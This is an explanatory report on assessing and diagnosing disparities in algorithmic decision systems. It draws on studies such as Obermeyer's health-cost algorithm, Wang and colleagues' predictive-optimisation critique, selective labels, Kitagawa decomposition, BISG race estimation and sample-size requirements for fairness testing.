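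Only 4 of the 29 hazards concerned AI, which the organisations used for tasks such as writing job advertisements and interview questions. The others included job descriptions tailored to a favoured candidate, tired reviewers, and senior committee members who dominated the discussion. The two analysts worked separately and had only 13 of the 29 hazards in common, so a third analyst might well have found more. The school's managers pointed out a gap concerning informal personnel cases outside the official procedure, in what one of them called the "messy world around these processes".

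The managers accepted most of the hazards and thought most of the proposed changes were feasible. However, the school rejected the claim that nobody oversaw recruitment, because one manager already had to approve every stage of hiring a professor. The manufacturer's director called the risk from differing CV formats "super realistic" but refused to introduce a standard application form because she thought it was too impersonal for the company. Other objections concerned cost, the burden on candidates and the difficulty of scheduling large committees. The manufacturer's feedback session lasted only 30 minutes, or about two minutes for each hazard and its remedy.

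A study this small can show that the procedure is workable and that managers recognise what it finds, but not that hiring becomes fairer, because the researchers did not test the changes in practice and no candidates took part. They also did not compare the method with an ordinary discussion among the same managers, which might have found as much. People reviewed the applications at both organisations, so the method still needs a trial on a real process based on a predictive score.

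### Tests of whether to predict

Hazard analysis can improve a process that includes a model without asking whether the model should be there. To avoid the solutionism trap, the team has to ask that too. Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples and studied eight of them closely. The seven flaws they identified can serve as tests of a proposed system:

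- Will acting on the prediction help? One student may be likely to drop out because of poor marks and another because of a planned move to a different city. Extra teaching would help only the one with poor marks.
- Does the target variable capture what matters? ImpactPro, a US healthcare tool, predicted patients' costs in order to find those with the greatest needs, but people with poor access to care can have great needs and low costs.
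- Do the training data resemble the people the model will assess? The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data.
- Is the outcome predictable enough? The company Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool for predicting sepsis, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A later study found 0.63.
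- Can the developer justify the remaining differences in error rates between groups?
- Can people challenge a decision, and does the budget cover the cost of hearing them?
- Will people change their behaviour to get a better score? A proposed US scheme would have given kidneys to the patients likely to live longest with them. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have ranked higher, which weakened the incentive to look after them.

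Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. They also provide a rubric of 27 questions for challenging developers.

That evidence is weaker than it might seem from the count of 56 findings out of 56, because some findings rest on partial evidence, which can come from a similar product or from the researchers' own analysis. All seven findings for the life insurance tool Velogica are of this kind. Some of the flaws also affect the alternatives to a model. The impossibility theorems apply to human decisions too, and candidates also try to impress human interviewers. So a failed test is a reason to reject the model only if another way of deciding would do better.

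Coston and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the model predicts what its users think it predicts. They call this validity and treat it as a precondition for fairness. To test it, they suggest that a team imagine an oracle who knows the future and write down what the team would ask the oracle. For the hotline, the question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares that question with the outcomes in its records.

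The hotline's records contain two outcomes that a model could predict. One is whether someone reports the family again, which the agency knows for every case. However, people may report a family that has done no harm or fail to report one that has, and they are more likely to report poor families and families of colour than other families at the same level of risk. The other outcome is whether the agency removes the child from home, which it normally records only for cases it has investigated.

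Past decisions also affect the outcomes. Suppose investigators find families in difficulty and arrange services that prevent harm. A model trained on the results will rate such families as low risk and recommend leaving them alone, so they lose the services that made them safe. Statistical corrections generally require data on everything that influenced both the earlier decisions and the outcomes, or they give only a range of possible answers.

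Coston and colleagues present their protocol as an outline and leave the detailed questions to future work with the people who would use it. They also set no pass mark. Records never match the oracle's answer perfectly, so a team has to judge how much error it can accept.

### Fairness as a category error

A model can be valid and still serve an unjust purpose. Narayanan argues that calling an algorithm fair is effectively a category error, because it assigns a property to the wrong kind of thing. Fairness in an algorithm's statistics reveals little about what happens to people. Whether people are treated fairly depends on the whole institution, as Selbst and colleagues also argue, so nobody can calculate it from the model alone. In criminal justice, for example, even if a risk tool had equal error rates for every race, it would still be debatable whether the state may detain people for crimes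 they have not committed.

Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, which scores video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video greatly raised the score. A tool that scored applicants at random would satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds, but it would be useless to employers and demeaning to applicants.

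The argument is too strong for some settings, because how much a model's statistics matter depends largely on who can override it. In Johnson County, new thresholds would directly change who received help, whereas judges in Kentucky could override the score. Narayanan also acknowledges some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women, and regards fairness measures as useful for diagnosis.

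### When people decide without a model

If an organisation rejects a model, someone still has to make the decision, and that person may do worse than the model. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is often inconsistent, costly and biased, and that written rules can be crude or favour whichever groups lobbied for them. A model can also make discrimination easier to detect, because outsiders can measure its errors.

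Some of the best evidence for models comes from bail decisions. Narayanan cites a 2018 study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others, which simulated replacing judges' decisions with a model's predictions. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. In a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

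Real gains may be smaller, because such a simulation does not include judges who respond to the scores in different ways, as they did in Kentucky. The model may also be unnecessarily complicated. Wang and colleagues cite research by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and a formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS with 137. They also cite a finding that the Allegheny tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than those made before its introduction. A fair comparison needs local records of current decisions and should include a simple rule as well as the proposed model.

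A useful prediction sometimes leaves the hardest choice unresolved. An earlier paper by Kleinberg and others proposed using predicted mortality to decide who should have hip and knee replacements, since patients who die within a year gain little from them. Replacing the riskiest 10% of recipients with lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Other patients would benefit from those operations, so the plan might do more good than harm. But predicting mortality doesn't settle whether that benefit justifies making the others wait, and Wang and colleagues object that the plan gives patients no say.

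Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, leaves the flaws in place or causes other serious harm. Much then depends on who has to compare the alternatives. It is reasonable to ask the developer to do this, since the developer is proposing the change, but the organisation holds the records of its current decisions and should have to disclose how well those decisions work.

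### Proceed, change the goal, change the process or stop

The team can proceed if the target variable is close to the goal, people can get mistakes corrected, and there is good evidence that decisions would improve. The team does not have to automate the decisions. Narayanan thinks predictive tools should, for now, support human decision-makers instead of replacing them.

If the prediction is accurate but does not show whom to help, the team may need to change the goal. A college could estimate which students would benefit from tutoring instead of which are likely to leave. This means estimating the effect of an intervention, whereas many automated decision systems are designed for prediction (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Estimating an effect is harder because the college would need an experiment or strong assumptions about cause and effect. A lender asking a similar question might also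 have to wait years to see who repaid.

A change to the process may make the prediction unnecessary. Reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances without anyone predicting who will miss one. An employer can recruit more widely, and a college with too few places can draw lots among applicants who meet a minimum standard. Simple categories can also replace individual predictions. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave priority to groups such as older people and healthcare workers instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. People could understand the rules, argue about them and plan around them.

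Abandoning a model is the right decision when no available outcome is close enough to the goal, or when the errors would do too much damage. Oregon dropped a tool for choosing which families to investigate after critics reported racial bias in a similar tool in Allegheny County. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people in a survey whether they would rather be jailed for a given time or be the victim of a given crime, and concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. An agency that abandons a model still has its old process, and it should examine the disparities in that process just as carefully.

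## Finding out where a disparity comes from

To find the cause of a gap between groups, a team needs information beyond the size of the gap, such as a second measurement of the outcome or the results of changing one part of the system at a time. The table lists seven common causes, several of which may be present at once.

| Cause | Test that can reveal it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The target variable measures the wrong thing | Compare groups at the same score on a more direct measure of the goal | Train the model on a closer target, collecting new data if necessary |
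| Unequal recording of labels | Compare the labels with a measurement that covers everyone | Use the better measurement for the labels |
| Outcomes known only for people selected in the past | Approve a random sample of people who would normally be rejected, and see what happens | Add their outcomes to the training data, or report a range |
| Missing or noisy data | Compare gaps and errors in the records by group, then retrain with other ways of handling them | Repair the records, or handle the gaps differently |
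| Too few examples of a group | Check whether accuracy for the group rises as its examples increase | Collect more examples or more informative features |
| Real differences in circumstances, often due to past injustice | See whether the gap remains when the labels and data are good | Change the policy or the help on offer, or act on the earlier cause |
| Design choices, such as a cut-off | Change one choice at a time and measure the gap again | Choose an option that serves the purpose as well with a smaller gap |

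### Predicting cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) explains in unusual detail the mismatch between cost and need that Wang and colleagues criticise in ImpactPro. US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

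The algorithm did not use race. It used the previous year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, although the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care.

Testing the algorithm against its own target, patients' future costs, would have revealed little. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

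The disparity arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs underestimated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on transport, work and childcare, on mistrust of the health system, and on doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but they did not measure how much each factor contributed.

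To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used information about patients' later health that no hospital would have when selecting patients.

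A hospital could realistically change the target instead. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on different targets and examined the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest:

| Target variable | Share of all costs found | Share of avoidable costs found | Share of chronic conditions found | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
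| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group and captured more of the illness. It captured less of the total spending, but almost as much of the spending on emergencies and hospital stays, which these programmes mainly aim to prevent.

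The doctors who reviewed patients did not solve the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share of enrolled patients to 26.9%.

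The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the same features and training process, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer then began working on a better version.

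### What later studies found

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report that they replicated the finding in other healthcare settings. After working with dozens of organisations, they consider a wrong target far more common than unrepresentative training data. However, they give no counts, and organisations that seek their help may not be typical. They also warn that basic checks cannot reveal a wrong target, because they compare the model only with its existing target.

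*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the algorithm would have passed even a conventional test of validity, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is plausible for a test of all patients together, since sicker people generally cost more to treat. But *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the comparison that exposed the problem was also a validity test, made separately for each race. A team should therefore check how well a proxy works within each group as well as overall.

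Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that removing features can help when there is no better target. They used an artificial version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy, and trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, using the smaller model would have enrolled more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year.

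Past costs did harm because, of two equally ill patients, the one who cost more last year probably has better access to care. That patient is likely to cost more next year too, without being any sicker. More generally, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy that the model predicts, X the features already in the model and Z a feature that the team might add. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out reduces the mean squared error for Y when, averaged over X,

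Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

The same holds when the first covariance is zero and adding Z would change the prediction. A team can calculate the second covariance from its records, but it usually has to make an assumption about the first because it cannot observe Y. Someone who knows the setting has to judge whether that assumption is reasonable. The problem can also arise with neighbourhood when arrest is used as a proxy for offending.

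*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a method that automates part of the diagnosis by estimating how many examples a model would need to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the estimates differ greatly, the label may mean different things for different groups. The test needed only 1,024 patients from the health-cost data. The estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when total cost defined high risk, but the researchers detected no difference when chronic conditions defined it.

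AEquity can also indicate whether to collect more examples, and from which group. On chest X-rays, using it to guide data collection narrowed gaps in accuracy by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The team still has to decide what the model should find, since AEquity can only compare labels that someone has proposed, and differences between the groups' records may reflect real differences in their illnesses.

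### Unequal, missing and scarce records

Labels can be wrong more often for one group even when the target is right. The US national health survey asks people whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes and gives them a blood test. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots et al., 2023) used both sources to test a model trained only on doctors' diagnoses. The model underestimated the risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race and ethnicity were among its features. Unequal access to doctors may be part of the reason, since people who seldom see a doctor are less likely to get a diagnosis. To remedy this, the paper used both blood tests and diagnoses as labels.

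Few employers or lenders can check their labels against anything as good as a blood test. An employer that suspects its supervisors of marking one group down could ask other assessors to rate a sample of the same work without knowing who did it. If the gap between groups is smaller in the new ratings, the original labels account for part of the disparity.

Often the organisation has no label for the people it rejected. A lender learns who repaid only among those it approved, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 people from one group applied for loans, the lender approved 140 of them, and 126 of those repaid. The recorded repayment rate is 90%. If none of the other 860 would have repaid, the rate for the whole group is 12.6%, and if all of them would have, it is 98.6%. A model trained on the 140 may still look accurate, because the lender tests it on other applicants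 it approved.

Those 140 people are probably unusual, because loan officers may have approved some of them for reasons missing from the records, such as a convincing explanation for a late payment. A model trained without those reasons will be too optimistic about applicants who look the same on paper. Comparing groups is also misleading if officers demanded stronger applications from one group, because its approved members may then repay more reliably than they would have under equal standards.

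To learn more, the lender could approve 100 of the 860 at random. If 70 repaid, the estimate for the whole group would be about 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 81%. The other 30 would have defaulted, which harms both them and the lender, so the lender should keep such loans small. If the lender assigns applications to officers at random, the additional approvals by more lenient officers provide similar evidence without a new trial. If neither approach is possible, the lender should report a range instead of a single figure.

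Feature values can also be missing. Teams often delete incomplete records or fill the gaps with estimates, and either can affect one group more than another. Black and colleagues cite a medical study by Jeanselme and others in which different ways of filling gaps gave very similar overall performance but different disparities in accuracy. A team therefore needs to compare these methods by group before choosing one.

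A group may also have too few examples for a model to learn from. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research on speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, probably because the training data included too little speech from Black speakers. However, Black and colleagues cite studies in which larger datasets did not always reduce disparities. If adding examples from a group no longer improves accuracy for that group, the team probably needs different features.

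### Real differences and design choices

Good data will not remove a gap that reflects a real difference. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used the better diabetes labels and included race and ethnicity as features, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients had a risk above 1.5%, the level at which screening is worthwhile. Equal screening rates would require thresholds of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they needed, and some white patients would get one that did them more harm than good.

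A difference between groups can be real and still result from injustice. If banks refused mortgages to one group for generations, its members may have smaller savings today, and a lender may measure those savings accurately. Better measurement will not close the gap in savings, but the lender could offer smaller first loans, and a government could help people build savings.

Design choices can create a gap even when the underlying data are sound. In the diabetes study, removing race and ethnicity from the model meant that a score of 1% corresponded to an actual rate of about 0.5% for white patients and 1.6% for Asian patients. Putting them back corrected the scores, though the law or patients' objections may rule this out in some settings. In tax audits, Emily Black and others found that predicting how much tax someone had misreported selected very different people from predicting whether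 the amount exceeded a set limit.

### Splitting a gap into parts

A disparity with several causes can be easier to investigate in parts. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B. Some applicants have thin credit files, which contain little borrowing history.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants with full files | 90% | 70% |
| Approval rate with a full file | 64% | 54% |
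| Share of applicants with thin files | 10% | 30% |
| Approval rate with a thin file | 24% | 14% |
| Overall approval rate | 60% | 42% |

If group B had group A's mix of files but kept its own approval rates, its overall rate would be 0.9 × 54% + 0.1 × 14% = 50%. So 8 of the 18 points go with the mix of files, and 10 remain. For any set of categories k, let s be the share of a group's applicants in a category and r their approval rate. The gap between the groups is then

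Σ (s_Ak − s_Bk) × r_Bk + Σ s_Ak × (r_Ak − r_Bk).

The first sum is the 8 points and the second is the 10. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition. Here the answer is the same whichever group's mix is the standard, because the groups' approval rates differ by 10 points for both kinds of file. Usually the choice changes the answer somewhat. If group B's approval rate for thin files were 24%, the total gap would be 15 points, and the difference in mix would account for 6 points with A's mix as the standard or 8 with B's.

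The two parts need different investigations. To address the 8 points, the lender could look for other evidence about people with thin files, such as rent payments. The 10 points are a gap between people with the same kind of file, so the lender should examine their debts and incomes, the labels, and any cases where staff overrode the score.

Lowering group B's threshold could close the whole gap without addressing either part. Suppose it raised approvals in group B by 18 points for both kinds of file, to 72% for full files and 32% for thin ones. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 60%, and a monitoring report that compared only overall rates would show no problem. But group B would still have three times as many thin files, and applicants with thin files would still be much less likely to get a loan. Among people with the same kind of file, group B's approval rate would now be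 8 points higher. If the original 10 points came from an error in some applicants' recorded income, the error would remain, and the new approvals might go to people it hadn't affected.

The split doesn't prove that thin files cause 8 points of the gap. People with thin files may be younger or have lower incomes, and adding to their files might not change the decision. Splitting by income instead of file type could give quite different figures. Attributing 8 points to thin files also doesn't justify them. Group B may have more thin files because banks used to turn its members away. The remaining 10 points could come from discrimination, a legitimate difference that the lender did not include, or both.

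With few applicants, part of the gap may also be due to chance. If the figures come from 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 5 to 15 points for full files and from 1 to 19 for thin ones. With 200 applicants in each group, the interval for thin files runs from about −11 to 31 points, so the lender could not tell which group had the advantage. Ferrara recommends a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones, along with a calculation of the smallest gap detectable in the data.

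Ferrara also describes a test for auditors who have applicants' features and a model's ranking but cannot see how the model works. The test uses the task-relevant features to predict both the ranking and the group variable, removes the predicted part of each, and checks whether the remainders are still associated. It can handle more complicated relationships than a table with two kinds of file, but someone still has to decide which features are relevant to the task.

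### Searching the whole pipeline

The lender's 10 unexplained points could have arisen at almost any stage of building or using the model. Black and colleagues call these stages the pipeline, which runs from deciding whether a model is viable, through defining the problem, collecting and preparing data, training and testing, to using the model in practice. In their pipeline-aware approach, a team that finds a disparity looks at every stage for choices that could have produced it. The team tries alternatives to the choices that seem most likely to have caused it, retrains the model if necessary and measures again, repeating this until the result is acceptable. The team keeps monitoring the model after launch.

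The lender, for example, might replace "any missed payment" with "default within two years" as the target, then test another way of handling blank fields, then compare how often staff override the score for each group. Testing one change at a time makes the results easier to interpret, but a change may help only in combination with another. Black and colleagues list such interactions among the subjects that need more research.

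Kit Rodolfa and Rayid Ghani, co-authors of this paper, also took part in the four-problem comparison in which group-specific thresholds worked well. But such thresholds cannot correct a wrong label. If a hospital used cost as its label and set thresholds to equalise true positive rates, high-cost patients of each race would be equally likely to be selected, but Black patients who were very ill and had received little care could still be left out.

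Searching for a less discriminatory model at only one stage of the pipeline can take a long time. In 2020 the online lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to an investigation of Upstart's model. The investigators found a legally relevant racial difference in approvals, then trained models on different combinations of features to look for one that was less discriminatory. They found one, but it performed somewhat worse, and it was unclear whether the law would accept it as equivalent. By then Upstart had updated its model. Black and colleagues think a search across the whole pipeline might have found a better model sooner, but nobody carried one out.

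The approach also requires skill. In a classroom exercise, 37 graduate students who had already studied machine learning heard a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, then spent half an hour diagnosing a harm in a field of their choice. Students working on child welfare suggested that a tool was biased against Black families because it recorded race only as white, Black or other, but those categories would not explain the bias. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more. The exercise is weak evidence of how experienced teams would perform, because it had no comparison group and the students had little time. Still, the results are a reason to require teams to explain how a suspected cause would produce the gap, and then test that explanation.

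Tools for those tests are scarce. Black and colleagues searched about 1,000 fairness papers and found roughly 300 that examined a particular stage of the pipeline. Research concentrated on changing the model during training, and they found no tools for measuring how data preparation choices affect disparities. They offer a documentation form called Pipeline Cards but report no trial showing that teams using their approach produce fairer decisions.

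### When the data cannot identify the cause

Further analysis of the data does not always show where a disparity comes from. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend drawing a causal model, a diagram of which factors affect which others, but warn that several such models can usually account for the same data. In their example, records of visa decisions could look identical whether or not officials took religion into account. Choosing between the explanations requires an experiment or knowledge from outside the data.

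An experiment could show doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. If the doctors recommend different treatments, the name caused the difference. If their recommendations match, discrimination may still occur in other ways, because a name captures only a small part of what ethnicity involves. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues raise the more basic problem that it may be impossible to say precisely what changing a person's race would mean. Questions about something an organisation can change, such as a missing record or a rule on income, are easier to answer.

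*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) describes ExDis, software that searches a dataset for subgroups in which a disparity is especially large or reversed, and for factors that contribute to the disparity in each subgroup. It might find, for example, that most of the lender's remaining gap occurs among self-employed applicants. The lender would still need to check this finding, because a factor missing from the data could be the real cause.

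When an important factor is missing, Kusner and Loftus advise testing how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about it. Suppose the lender has poor records of informal debts but can show from a sample of bank statements that these debts account for at most 4 of the 10 remaining points. Something else must then explain at least 6 points, even though the lender does not know exactly how much the debts matter. Meanwhile, the lender could start accepting rent records from applicants who offer them, which may help people with thin files whatever the cause of the 10 points.

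Kusner and Loftus consider it a warning sign if ethnicity influences nearly every factor in the diagram. In that case, they argue, adjusting the algorithm would only cover up problems in a system that needs fundamental change.

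## Settling the groups, the data and the legal limits

Nearly every test for the cause of a disparity compares groups. An assessor therefore has to choose the groups, find out who belongs to them and check what the law allows. Any of these steps can rule out a method that otherwise looks suitable.

### Which groups to compare

The groups that discrimination law names are the minimum to consider, and some legal lists are open-ended. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) quotes the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, language, property or disability.

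Other groups belong on the list if there is a plausible reason the process would treat their members worse. A lender might add people with thin credit files, and a child welfare agency might add families who rely on public services and so leave longer records. Staff and the people affected can suggest groups that an analyst would miss. The assessor should write the list down before seeing any results, because someone who chooses groups afterwards can leave out one with awkward results or pick one whose gap arose by chance.

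Checking one characteristic at a time can hide disparities between groups defined by a combination of characteristics. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants in each of four groups, and selects 30% of Black men and white women but only 10% of white men and Black women. The selection rate is then 20% for each race and each sex, so a report on race and sex separately would show no disparity. But the number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 groups, many of them small.

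### How many people a comparison needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Its significance level is the chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. With 80% power and a 5% level, the number of people needed in each group to distinguish the rates p₁ and p₂ is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

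| Selection rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 20% and 15% | about 900 |
| 20% and 18% | about 6,000 |

Estimating error rates requires larger samples, because each rate is calculated from only some of the applicants. To distinguish a true positive rate of 80% from one of 75%, an employer needs about 1,100 capable applicants in each group. If only a fifth of applicants are capable, the employer needs about 5,500 applicants per group.

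Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. An employer with no disparities that ran 30 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 79% chance of at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 30, which raises the number of people needed from 900 to roughly 1,800.

Few organisations have that many people in each combined group. The benchmark in *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, has 78 subgroups. The median subgroup has 308 patients, and only 30 patients are both Black and uninsured.

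In the smallest groups, even the rejection of every member may not be enough to demonstrate a disadvantage. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates what share of a group would have to be rejected to demonstrate one. In a simplified version of that calculation, if an employer rejects 80% of all applicants, the chance of rejecting all 10 members of a group at the same rate is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so rejecting all of them would not be significant at the 5% level. The group would need at least 14 members for that result to be significant.

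### What to do about small groups

When a group is too small for a test to detect a gap reliably, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating the group as unresolved. The worst response is to report only that the test found no significant difference. In the paper's simulations, the test detected the same 15-point gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the group and 95% with 120. The paper also recommends reporting each group's size, its raw gap, a confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. For example, if 180 of an employer's 10,000 applicants are Black women over 40 and the usual selection rate is 20%, the smallest detectable gap is about 8 points, so a gap of 5 points remains possible even if the test finds no significant difference.

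The employer can combine several years of records, if the process has not changed much, or merge similar groups. Merging is risky if it puts people with little in common into an "other" category, where one group's advantage can cancel another's disadvantage.

A statistical model can avoid some of this merging by estimating all the groups together. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates of a system's performance even for groups with fewer than 25 people. Such a model uses data on all women and all older applicants to improve its estimate for older women, but it may underestimate a problem that affects only older women.

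Another approach relaxes the standard for small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) examines a rule from Kearns and others that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population and requires the result to stay below a limit. With a limit of 0.01, a 3-point gap affecting half the population fails (0.015), but a 30-point gap affecting 2% of it passes (0.006). The weighting makes statistical sense because estimates for small groups are uncertain, but it is hard to defend as a standard of fairness because it tolerates the largest gaps in the smallest groups.

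When the numbers are too small for any of these, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining the process itself, including its rules, the features it uses and documented practice. For example, an assessor can see, without waiting for 900 carers to apply, that a screening rule rejecting anyone with a two-year break in employment will probably exclude carers more often than other applicants.

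### When nobody recorded group membership

Many organisations do not know their applicants' race, sometimes because the law stops them from asking, as US credit law does for most loans other than mortgages.

Asking people which groups they belong to is usually the best option where it is lawful. An employer can use a voluntary form and keep the answers away from recruiters. Some applicants will decline, and those who expect discrimination may decline more often. But the employer knows its decision on every applicant, so it can compare the selection rates of those who answered and those who did not. If the rates differ, the people who answered are not representative of all applicants.

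A trusted third party can sometimes do the comparison instead. A lender might send its decisions, under code numbers, to a statistical agency that already holds demographic records. The agency matches the two sets and returns only group totals, so the lender never learns anyone's race. Some records will not match, and the agency has to withhold very small totals because they could identify people.

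The remaining option is to estimate. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a widely used method in the United States, estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. As *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains, it uses census figures for how common a surname s is within each race r, and for the racial make-up of each area g:

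P(r | s, g) = P(s | r) × P(r | g) / Σ P(s | r′) × P(r′ | g)

The sum runs over all racial groups r′. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 4,000 white people have a certain surname, and ignore other groups for simplicity.

| Black share of the area | Estimated probability that a resident with this surname is Black |
|---|---|
| 60% | 86% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

A Black applicant with this surname who lives in a mostly white area will therefore count mainly as white. *STRATA* (2025) cites research by Argyle and Barber that found this kind of error among minorities in affluent neighbourhoods. Overall accuracy is often in the low-to-mid-80 per cent range.

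The formula also assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and location are unrelated. This fails if, for instance, Chinese and Filipino Americans, who share a census category, tend to live in different places. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, reduce this problem by adding voter records that show which surnames occur where. They also found that BISG's errors run in a consistent direction within subpopulations, so a larger sample will not cancel them out. The census adds further errors by undercounting minorities and leaving many of their rarer surnames off its lists.

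Misclassification usually makes a disparity look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other group, and the errors are unrelated to approval, the estimated rates are 56% and 44%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. However, errors that depend on income can make the gap look larger. If the Black applicants whom BISG counts as white are mostly affluent and likely to be approved, leaving them out lowers the estimated approval rate for Black applicants. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending by Greenwald and others in which proxy errors biased measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

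McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, offer a correction called BIRDiE. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. On North Carolina voter records, which include race, it cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption is less plausible in hiring, where a recruiter may react to the name itself.

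An organisation that uses BISG should ask a random sample of people for their race, where the law allows, and compare the answers with the estimates. BISG cannot estimate disability, religion or any other characteristic that the census does not link to surnames.

### What the law allows in testing but not in decisions

Testing uses group membership to examine decisions, which doesn't change anyone's outcome. A decision rule that uses group membership can be disparate treatment under US law and direct discrimination under UK law. Exceptions are narrow and vary by setting. US employment law, for instance, specifically bars different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

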